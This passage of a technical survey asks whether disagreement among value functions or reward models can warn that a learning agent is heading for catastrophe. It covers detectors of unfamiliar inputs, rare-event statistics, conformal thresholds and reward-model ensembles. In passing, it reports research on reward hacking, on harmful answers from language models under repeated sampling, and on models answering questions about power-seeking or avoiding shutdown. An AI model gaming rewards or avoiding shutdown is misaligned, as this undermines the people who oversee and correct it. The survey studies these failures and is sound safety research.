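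v_k(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏv(s_k)

If the model and the value function are both correct, the value estimate is the same for every number of imagined steps k. Suppose v assigns a state a value of 0.8. One imagined step brings no reward and leads to a state that v values at 0.5, so with γ = 0.9 the second estimate is 0.45. A second imagined step ends in lava with a reward of −1, which makes the third estimate −0.9. The three estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.73, so the model, the value function or both must be wrong. Filos and colleagues call the set of estimates an implicit value ensemble.

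In one experiment, an agent trained on five games with program-generated levels, and the number of training levels varied. Disagreement was low on the training levels regardless of their number. It was higher on unseen levels, but it fell as the number of training levels rose, while the agent's score on those unseen levels improved.

This may explain why disagreement helped less in CoinRun after training on more levels. With more training, the estimates for an unseen level move closer together, so the remaining falls come with less disagreement. But Filos and colleagues compared averages over whole groups of levels, and disagreement can be higher on average on unseen levels without rising before the particular jump that ends in lava.

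They also tested a cautious policy that avoided disagreement, using the small grid with one cell missing from the data. The policy remained robust when they raised the randomness of the environment from 0.1 to 0.5. The missing cell was unfamiliar but harmless, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy would avoid a catastrophe.

An implicit ensemble has its own route to shared error, because all the estimates depend on the same value function and all but one on the same model. Dreamer, another agent in the study, learns its value function only from situations that its model imagines. Training pushes the two towards agreement, and it could do so even where the model is wrong. (Disagreement was still useful for exploration with that agent.)

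### Value ensembles as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Research on out-of-distribution detection tests whether an ensemble can detect that its surroundings have changed, without testing whether it can predict danger. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross a small grid from left to right and tested them on crossing from right to left. With ten value heads on a shared network, the variance among the heads' estimates fell on the training task as the agent learned, and stayed higher on the mirrored task throughout.

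They compared this with dropout, a method that needs less compute. It switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the network's output varies. Dropout was unreliable. At some points in training, its uncertainty estimate was lower on the mirrored grid than on the familiar one.

The follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), added an explicit threshold of the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, about 16% of familiar situations would trigger a false alarm, which is a lot for an agent at work. The researchers moved the start and goal further and further from their training positions, and did the same with the landing pad in LunarLander, a rocket-landing game.

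The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unfamiliar samples that trigger an alarm). In the grid, the value ensembles scored from 0.67 for the smallest change to 0.96 for a large one. The best score in LunarLander was 0.90. Dropout never exceeded 0.74 in the grid or 0.48 in LunarLander.

The lowest of the ensemble scores is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flags everything also scores 0.67 if familiar and unfamiliar samples are equally common. The smallest change moved the start and goal by only one column each, so about two thirds of the layouts labelled unfamiliar could have come up in training, and a good detector should not flag those. The more relevant finding for a stop rule is that, at least on average, the agent's reward fell as its ensemble's uncertainty rose.

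Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) came closer to testing for danger, because it set out to use altered environments in which the trained agent failed. The results varied widely by task. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, an ensemble averaged an AUC of 0.88 over five trials when the pole was four times its usual length. In Pendulum, with a different learning algorithm, ensembles averaged no more than about 0.6 on any altered version, and dropout did better.

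In the video game Pong, the best AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.83 as the researchers added more random noise to the picture. With motion blur, it fell from 0.91 for moderate blur to 0.84 for the heaviest. A stronger disturbance doesn't always cause more disagreement, so an engineer can't assume that a detector that works on small changes will also work on large ones.

### Uncertainty about what comes later

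All of these detectors respond to the present input, but an agent in a familiar state can have a plan that leads somewhere it knows nothing about. Value estimates should help here because they cover the whole future. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that depends on looking ahead in this way.

Their agents learned from recordings of a policy that finds doors of a given colour in a grid. The policy was expert at most tasks but always failed at some, such as opening doors in the north wall. An agent trained to do better than the recordings therefore plans moves that the data don't cover. Before each attempt, the agent could reject a fixed selection of door colours, and it then had to go to one of the rest. These are the average rewards:

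| How the agent chose what to reject | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Novelty of the first state and action | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Disagreement, 3 value functions | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Disagreement, 15 value functions | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Disagreement, 35 value functions | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| The new single-model method | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Rejecting the tasks with the most disagreement nearly doubled the reward in both cases when the ensemble was large. Rejecting tasks by novelty was worse than rejecting them at random, because almost every starting situation was in the data and novelty was a poor predictor of where the plan would lead.

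The new method in the last row replaces the ensemble with a test that has a known answer. Zanger and colleagues take a fixed random network g and compute the rewards that would make g the correct value function, which are g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′) for each recorded step. They then train a second network to learn g from those rewards alone. Its error is larger where the recordings don't cover the plan, so they use the size of the error as the measure of uncertainty. For infinitely wide networks, the expected value of this measure equals the variance of an ensemble. The method performed about as well as an ensemble of 35 value functions, so the compute needed to train a large ensemble is probably not the main obstacle to using this kind of signal.

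In a simpler experiment, the agent moved along a chain of familiar states and might take an action that nobody had recorded. The variance of 128 value functions was already high near the start of the chain, well before that action. Value disagreement can therefore give early warning in principle, but in CoinRun its contribution faded beyond a single step. This is possibly because training could carry uncertainty back from the unrecorded action through the chain's familiar states, while on a new CoinRun level the agent's whole view is new.

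The door experiment is the strongest recent evidence that an agent can use value disagreement to decide what not to attempt, but it did not test whether disagreement predicts catastrophes. The agent lost only reward when it failed. It also had to reject a fixed number of tasks, so it needed to rank them but never had to decide whether any was dangerous enough to refuse.

Deciding when to stop the agent requires a threshold, so the size of the value estimate must be meaningful. Recent work on value calibration aims to provide such estimates. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a value function as calibrated if its predictions are right on average within each group of states with similar predicted values. For example, if a hundred states have a predicted value of 0.5, their rewards plus discounted next values should average 0.5. This helps correct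 systematic optimism, but a group can meet the condition while containing both excellent and fatal states.

Other methods calibrate the disagreement itself. *CARE-VI* (2026) does this before using disagreement as a proxy for error in the value estimates. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration, which scales the uncertainty by comparing predictions with data held back from training. Both aim to improve learning, and neither measures whether an agent stops before a catastrophe. Conformal methods also assume that the held-back data resembles what the agent meets later, an assumption that fails in unfamiliar settings.

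### Dangers that training did not include

Kenton and colleagues tested their agents on levels with new layouts but the same lava as in training. The agents had already fallen into it many times in the simulator. The experiments therefore measure how well what agents learned about a familiar danger carries over to a new place. They can't show whether disagreement would rise near a new kind of danger, and they include no trial in which an alarm led anyone to step in.

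In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid, then added a type of obstacle missing from training. The signal was disagreement about which action to take. Using it reduced the probability of hitting the new obstacle, averaged over all positions of the agent and the obstacle, from 4.2% to 0.39%, but caused false alarms in 11.5% of cases.

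Some of the false alarms occurred where two routes were equally good, so the agents disagreed even though none of them was wrong. Eilers and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the new obstacle with a familiar one and subtracting the disagreement that remained. Misses fell to 0.25% with about the same number of false alarms. However, the correction requires someone to know which object is unfamiliar, and an ensemble is hardly needed to detect an object that has already been identified. The figures also assume that the agent gets around the obstacle safely after every alarm.

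The new obstacle was visible in the input, but other changes are harder to see. The evidence on them comes mostly from ensembles that predict the next state instead of the value. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) simulated nine faults in LunarLander, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered physics. Disagreement had an average AUC of 0.72, fourth among eight detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, 2024) found that leading detectors miss disturbances that are correlated over time. A slowly drifting sensor would produce disturbances of this kind.

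How well disagreement predicts error depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared the disagreement among five predictors with their errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.68 when the behaviour resembled the task policy and 0.03 when it was random.

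Disagreement failed most clearly as a warning in *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026), where the floor became slippery partway through a simulated robot's block-pushing run. Prediction error nearly tripled, but disagreement among the three predictors fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A lighting change that didn't affect the physics raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

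Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the predictors' use of the block's position but not its response to the last push, which would reveal a slippery floor. All three predictors leave out this information, so adding more varied members to the ensemble probably wouldn't help.

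## How does the rarity of catastrophes affect detection?

The three predictors on the slippery floor agreed because all of them left out the same information. An ensemble can also agree simply because the catastrophe never happened during training. After training, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if catastrophes are rare enough, and a test that ends without one provides little evidence of how often they happen.

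### How many members have an example

Suppose a catastrophe happens in one run out of 10,000 on average, and the agent trains on 10,000 runs. The chance that all of them go well is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

So 37% of the time, no member of the ensemble has an example to learn from, and adding members doesn't help.

If the data contain exactly one catastrophe, the way the engineer samples them affects which ensemble members train on it. With the bootstrap, each member's resample includes the catastrophe with a probability of about 63%. Among five members, the chance that all have it is 0.63⁵, or 10%, and the chance that none has it is 0.7%, so the members differ in whether they have an example about 89% of the time. If every member trains on the full dataset instead, as in a standard deep ensemble, all five have it.

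This advantage of the bootstrap doesn't show up in the usual comparisons. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, but they measured average performance, which a single rare run barely affects.

The difference in exposure disappears quickly as examples accumulate:

| Catastrophes in the data | Chance that five bootstrap members differ in having an example |
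|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 3% |

That isn't a loss in itself, because once every member has an example, the mean can serve as the warning. But 10,000 runs may well contain no catastrophes, or several. Averaged over the possible numbers of catastrophes, the chance that the five members differ is only about 44%.

These figures measure exposure to catastrophes in the training data and don't predict what a network will output. A member whose data include one catastrophe in 10,000 runs may barely change its estimates in response. A member that saw none may still give a dangerous step a low value because it learned from near misses. Even when every member's data include a danger, they can all make the same error about it.

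The ideal stop signal would be a value estimate that gave the probability of catastrophe at every step. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* why it is hard to get. At the start of a run, this probability equals the overall catastrophe rate, so computing it means measuring that rate. Learning the estimate from ordinary runs is also hard, because if catastrophes occur in one run in 10,000, it takes 10,000 runs on average to get one positive example.

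### A driving agent that stayed uncertain about rare situations

The best evidence that disagreement can persist in rare situations comes from a driving simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained ten Q-networks to drive a car across a junction with up to four other vehicles. Each network included a fixed random prior, and each new experience had a one-half probability of being added to each network's memory. A given collision therefore had a 99.8% chance of being stored in the memory of at least one network but not all ten.

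Hoel and colleagues measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean. It averaged about 0.04 for the actions the trained agent chose and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set the threshold at 0.2. The agent takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those below the threshold. If no action qualifies, it falls back on giving way and may brake twice as hard as usual.

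Without this rule, the trained agent still had occasional collisions in situations like those in training. In one, it braked too late, and the disagreement rose sharply as it did so. With the rule, it braked in time and had no collisions in any of the 100 test episodes. Hoel and colleagues explain that training seldom updates the networks on rare states, so the trainable networks don't learn to cancel out their different priors there. The rule also prevented most collisions when other cars drove at up to 20 metres per second, although the fastest in training had a target speed of 12.

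This is one of the few experiments to show that a stop rule based on value disagreement raised the alarm early enough to prevent crashes. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because the signal is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it also rises when the mean is low. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the signal is 0.11 when the mean is 0.9, which the rule allows, and 0.25 when the mean is 0.4, which it blocks. The signal would therefore rise before many collisions even if the standard deviation stayed the same.

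The situations were also probably not very rare. Collisions occurred in a set of only 100 episodes, which would be unlikely at a rate of one in 10,000. And the researchers chose the threshold after looking at the same 100 episodes on which they then reported no collisions.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that an agent takes a million steps and 100 of them are catastrophic. A detector catches 90% of the catastrophic steps and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones:

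| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic steps | 90 | 10 |
| Safe steps | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.9%. Someone who answers every alarm will find a real danger about once every 112 times.

The detector isn't a bad one. If half of the steps were catastrophic, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Only the base rate p, the share of steps that are catastrophic, has changed:

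precision = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

In the million-step example, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to about 0.009% without lowering the detection rate.

The AUC doesn't reflect how rare catastrophes are. The detector flags 1% of safe steps and 90% of catastrophic ones, which is one point on its ROC curve. Joining that point to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.945, which looks excellent. Yet at least half of the alarms are real only in a strip along the plot's left edge, about a ten-thousandth of its width. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people misread ROC plots in this way when one class is rare, and recommend plotting precision against recall instead. The warning applies to Kenton and colleagues'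 ROC curves for CoinRun.

Even a low false-alarm rate per step can interrupt many safe runs. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 1% per step, they interrupt 63% of safe 100-step runs. In practice false alarms cluster, so the share would be lower, but an engineer who wants few interrupted runs has to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per run.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

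Low precision doesn't by itself make a detector useless. Let p now be the probability that carrying on leads to catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of stopping. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L. If stopping reliably prevents the catastrophe, it costs only C. The agent should therefore stop when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

(If stopping prevents only half of the catastrophes, the threshold on p doubles.)

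Suppose it costs $50 to pause a database migration while someone checks the copy, and losing the records would cost $1 million. The agent should stop when the probability of losing them exceeds 1 in 20,000. With the detector above, the probability after an alarm is about 1 in 112, so the agent should stop even though nearly every alarm is false. Without an alarm, the probability is about 1 in 99,000, so the agent should continue.

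The agent should ignore alarms if the loss would be under about $5,600, because the expected loss after an alarm would be less than the $50 cost of stopping. For a loss over about $5 million, it should stop at every step, because the ten missed catastrophes would make it too risky to continue even without an alarm. The detector changes the right decision only for losses between those two figures. For a catastrophic loss, missed catastrophes therefore matter more than false alarms, and they are much harder to measure.

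The rule also requires a probability, which neither a standard deviation nor Kenton and colleagues' combined score provides. An engineer could count how often past steps with a similar score ended in catastrophe, but would need tens of thousands of steps at that score to recognise a probability of 1 in 20,000. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues describe a company that decides a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If stopping forfeits the benefit of one mile, the car should stop whenever the chance of an accident in that mile exceeds 1 in 100 million. The spread of estimates from five or ten networks is a very imprecise way to distinguish that chance from 1 in 10 million.

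### What a clean test record shows

Hoel and colleagues' agent completed 100 test episodes without a collision, but its true collision rate could still have been as high as 3%. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n runs without a failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three.

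To show that catastrophes happen in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without any. Testing the alarm takes even more runs. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of catastrophes, the tester needs about 60 catastrophes, and the alarm must catch all of them. At one catastrophe per 10,000 runs, that would take about 600,000 runs.

Published safety tests are often much smaller than this. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a language model fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, either before or after the fine-tuning. That result puts both failure rates below about 0.15% but can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Finding out by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

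### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

Many robotics researchers now set alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees an error rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest alarm score recorded in 19 successful runs. If a twentieth successful run is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that every ordering of the 20 runs is equally likely, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest score of all, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

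The engineer can also let the threshold vary during a run, as *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) does, to account for scores that normally rise at certain moments. The guarantee still covers only false alarms.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so it can't limit missed catastrophes. Random alarm scores would satisfy the guarantee on false alarms and catch about 5% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that without failure data or assumptions about unfamiliar situations, nobody can guarantee that the method detects failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee on false alarms also doesn't cover successful runs in unfamiliar conditions.

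Combining signals doesn't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its proposed actions are also uncertain. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but the system misses every failure that either signal would miss on its own.

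To limit missed catastrophes, the engineer has to calibrate on dangerous situations. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, did this for a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. In the driving case, a simulator predicts how close another car will come. Suppose an engineer has 19 situations in which a car came too close. The engineer sets the threshold at the largest distance the simulator predicted in any of them, and the system warns the driver whenever the predicted distance is at or below that threshold. By the same ranking argument, the system misses the next such situation at most 5% of the time. If the predictions are poor, the guarantee still holds but there are more false alarms. In many of Luo and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of safe situations set off a warning.

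The conformal guarantee needs fewer examples than the rule of three, which takes about 60 dangerous situations to establish the same 5%, because it is a weaker guarantee. It holds on average over all the sets of examples the engineer might have collected, but may not hold for the set the engineer actually has. With 19 calibration runs, there is a 38% chance that the threshold's true error rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found the same pattern in experiments, where the average error met the bound but many individual predictors did not.

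Misses can also be correlated. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter a lot to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation in two driving datasets. An average over hypothetical calibration sets isn't very reassuring for a catastrophe that must never happen.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a stricter method, which calibrates on both successes and failures and counts a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. The method accepts a threshold only if exact binomial tests support the required limits on both false alarms and misses, and sets none if no threshold passes. This would be a good rule for any stop signal, but it needs dozens of recorded failures.

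### Finding failures without waiting for them

If ordinary runs produce too few failures, testers can search for them deliberately. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2018 with a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester could easily run thousands of episodes and conclude that it never fell. The researchers trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of each agent, then used it to pick the starting conditions most likely to make the final version fail. Random testing needed 198 times as many episodes to find a failure in one domain and 3,100 times as many in the other. The method depends on the weaker versions failing in the same kinds of situation as the final one.

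But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not establish how probable it is. A tester who has deliberately searched for failures has to correct for that, usually by importance sampling. If a situation comes up in half of the tests but only one in 1,000 real runs, each failure in it counts as 0.002 of a failure. With these weights, the estimate is right on average, as long as the tests can produce every kind of failure that real use can.

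Much of the recent work applies this to language models, whose answers vary when a request is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. One, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. The researchers reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then reweighting the results to estimate the original model's rate. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured for one wording may not apply to another.

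Other methods differ mainly in how they make failures common enough to count. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and devote more of the sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Their "ensemble" is a set of samples, not networks. Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to produce the event. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling in their most easily verified tests. If a billion people run agents, even a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting a production database may be too high. But Yang and colleagues tested small models on events chosen because their true probabilities could be checked,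 not on real agent disasters.

Importance sampling gives badly wrong estimates when the altered model fails in different ways from the model being tested. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, the true failure rate was 1.2 in 10,000, and importance sampling gave less than a fiftieth of that. Their own method, ALE, reverses the change that safety fine-tuning made to the model's word choices, and continues past the pre-fine-tuning model until failures are common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast its logarithm is changing, then extrapolates the logarithm in a straight line back to the fine-tuned model.

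Using about 1,000 labelled attempts each, 37 of 41 estimates came within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. One of the four misses was a dangerous underestimate, at an eighth of the true rate. All the tests used short coding tasks and versions of a single model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across requests instead. Even a request the model has always refused has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, and most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest p. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given level falls in a straight line as the level rises. They fit that line to the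 ten highest scores and extend it.

In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts:

| Number of requests | Highest score expected | Probability of harm for that request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.9 | 8.5% |
| 100,000 | −0.6 | 16% |

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% came that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But each forecast relies on a line through ten points, which depends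 heavily on which requests happened to be in the test. The method also assumes that later requests will resemble the earlier ones.

They suggest using the same scores for live monitoring. They would use the highest recent score to judge how close a model is to a failure, and the fitted line to forecast how much longer the model could run at low risk. In principle, an agent could use this kind of stop rule if someone can estimate the probability of failure in each situation it meets.

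Failures from these searches could also help test an alarm based on disagreement, since ordinary runs produce so few. But an engineer can't simply put them into a conformal calculation, because they come from weaker agents, altered models or hand-picked situations and so aren't exchangeable with the failures that will occur in use. An alarm that catches every failure from the searches may still miss one in use.

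## Do learned rewards disagree where they are wrong?

The agents described so far mostly learned from a correctly specified reward, such as one that penalised falling into the lava. If the reward leaves out a danger, every value estimate trained on it does too, and the estimates can agree closely that a catastrophic step is safe. To reveal this kind of mistake, the members of an ensemble have to differ about the reward itself. They could be reward models, which are learned functions that score an outcome or a response as a stand-in for what people want. In small artificial worlds, ensembles of learned rewards do disagree about things missing from their training, and an agent can use this disagreement to act cautiously. Disagreement is a much weaker warning sign in reward models for language, because they often make the same mistakes.

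### A terrain the designer forgot

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought of and her reward doesn't penalise. If the robot takes the reward literally, it drives straight across the lava.

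Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, not as a definition of it. The robot considers many possible true rewards, each a set of weights w for how good or bad each terrain is. Their probabilities are

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w).

Here φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses in the training map when it follows the written reward. The number β is higher when Alice is assumed to be better at designing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make almost any design look good. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the lava weight has no effect on w·φ. It has no effect on Z(w) either, because no design could send the robot into lava on that map. Alice's reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava.

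The robot needs risk-averse planning to stay off lava it is uncertain about, as the researcher Rohin Shah notes in a comment on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). Suppose that lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. Their average is 0, the same as for harmless ground, so a planner that maximises expected reward treats the two alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. Crossing one lava cell then scores −10, so any detour that lowers the reward by less than 10 is better.

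However, the worst case depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. If an engineer shifts the scale so that one option scores zero under every possible reward, the robot takes that option unless another is better under all of them, so the zero point works like a fallback. If zero is set at the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay put when the rewards disagree strongly, which is close to a stop rule. In the researchers' comparison, the best zero point was the average terrain from training, which made the robot fall back on routes that resembled its training.

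With this planning, the robot reliably avoided lava in simple maps where it could identify each terrain directly. It also did well when it saw each cell only as 50 noisy numbers and Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target. The classifier probably labelled some lava cells as target before the robot had considered any uncertainty about the reward.

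The robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, because it treats everything new as potentially terrible. The method works only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the true reward. If the map encoded terrain as colour values, for instance, there might be no linear reward that penalised lava and still got everything else right.

### Caution without a list of dangers

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) replaced the explicit list of possible rewards with an ensemble of neural networks. In its first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, but the agent observes only the reward. After training on digits, the agent is shown pictures of clothing or letters.

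A single network that picked the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. This isn't surprising, since the agent guesses whenever any one of the ten digits has a higher predicted reward than asking for help.

The cautious agent uses 2,000 reward networks with different starting weights and data orders. In each of 100 rounds, the training method draws N of them at random, finds the k that give the current policy the lowest reward, and improves the policy against the average of those k. Setting k equal to N gives ordinary averaging, while 1-of-20 (k = 1, N = 20) is close to planning for the worst case. In an invented example, five networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0 for calling a boot a seven, and all five predict 0.25 for asking for help. An averaging agent guesses seven because the average prediction for that guess is 0.36,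 which is above 0.25. A 1-of-5 agent uses the lowest prediction, 0, so it asks for help.

When each picture was a separate decision, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing, 68% of the letters and only about 2% of the familiar digits. When one policy had to cover all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on 29% of them, because the method then selects networks that predict low rewards on average across thousands of pictures. An agent about to take one irreversible step is closer to the case where each picture is a separate decision.

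Many of the letters it did not ask about look like digits, such as "o", "s" and "z". The networks had presumably all learned to treat a round shape as a zero, and even a very pessimistic policy has nothing to act on when no network gives a low estimate.

The networks also have to agree about the safe option. Asking for help earned the same reward for every training picture, so training pushes each network towards a constant output for that action, whatever the picture. The 2025 version of *Learning to Be Cautious* tests a case without that agreement, adding noise to the rewards and training on only 1% of the digits. The networks then hadn't learned that help was reliable, and making the policy more pessimistic no longer made it ask for help. With 10% of the data, pessimism had a stronger effect than with the full dataset.

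In a driving task that comes closer to a real hazard, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but also on it in the test. Policies that used the average reward almost always drove at full speed, while the pessimistic ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Although nobody had told the agent that obstacles on the road were bad, some of the networks had extended the penalty for hitting an obstacle beside the road to hitting one on it, and the pessimistic policies gave those networks more weight. The caution therefore depended on at least a few networks extending the penalty correctly.

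These experiments show that an agent can learn caution from reward disagreement without a list of hazards. But the driving world is tiny, and the method assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is unsure only about the reward.

### A weaker signal in language models

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses. They fine-tune a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text, to score the response people preferred above the one they rejected. They then train another model to write responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward hacking is when that model learns to write responses that score well but aren't good.

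Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models indicates where the ensemble is wrong. They copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned it on a random subset of about half the comparisons between summaries. They first used disagreement to choose 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons for training, which worked no better than choosing at random.

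To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could calculate the exact error of each ensemble prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. If the relationship follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that the input with more disagreement in a pair also has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

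Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works well with little data because each copy stays close to that model, which also keeps the copies similar to one another.

Their models were small by current standards and did only one task. Later results are more mixed. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses disagreement among several output heads on one shared model to choose training data for reward models that score individual steps of reasoning. It finds that disagreement and a single model's own uncertainty complement each other. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they gave substantially different scores to the same responses.

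Some of that spread can be meaningless. Comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the model's predictions. Two reward models can score every response 5 points apart and still always agree on which response is better. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found that constant offsets couldn't explain all the variance between its models. Still, an engineer who wants to use the spread of raw scores to stop an agent has to remove the offsets first, for example with a training penalty that keeps the scores of each pair centred on zero.

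*RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives each response an interval of plausible scores around the predicted one. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses being compared don't overlap. Confident but wrong predictions matter most for a stop rule, because the agent would go ahead. *RewardUQ* found that model size and starting weights affected performance most. It suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This has a drawback for an ensemble if every member starts from the same tuned model, because the members then have even more in common.

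### Reward hacks that every member approved

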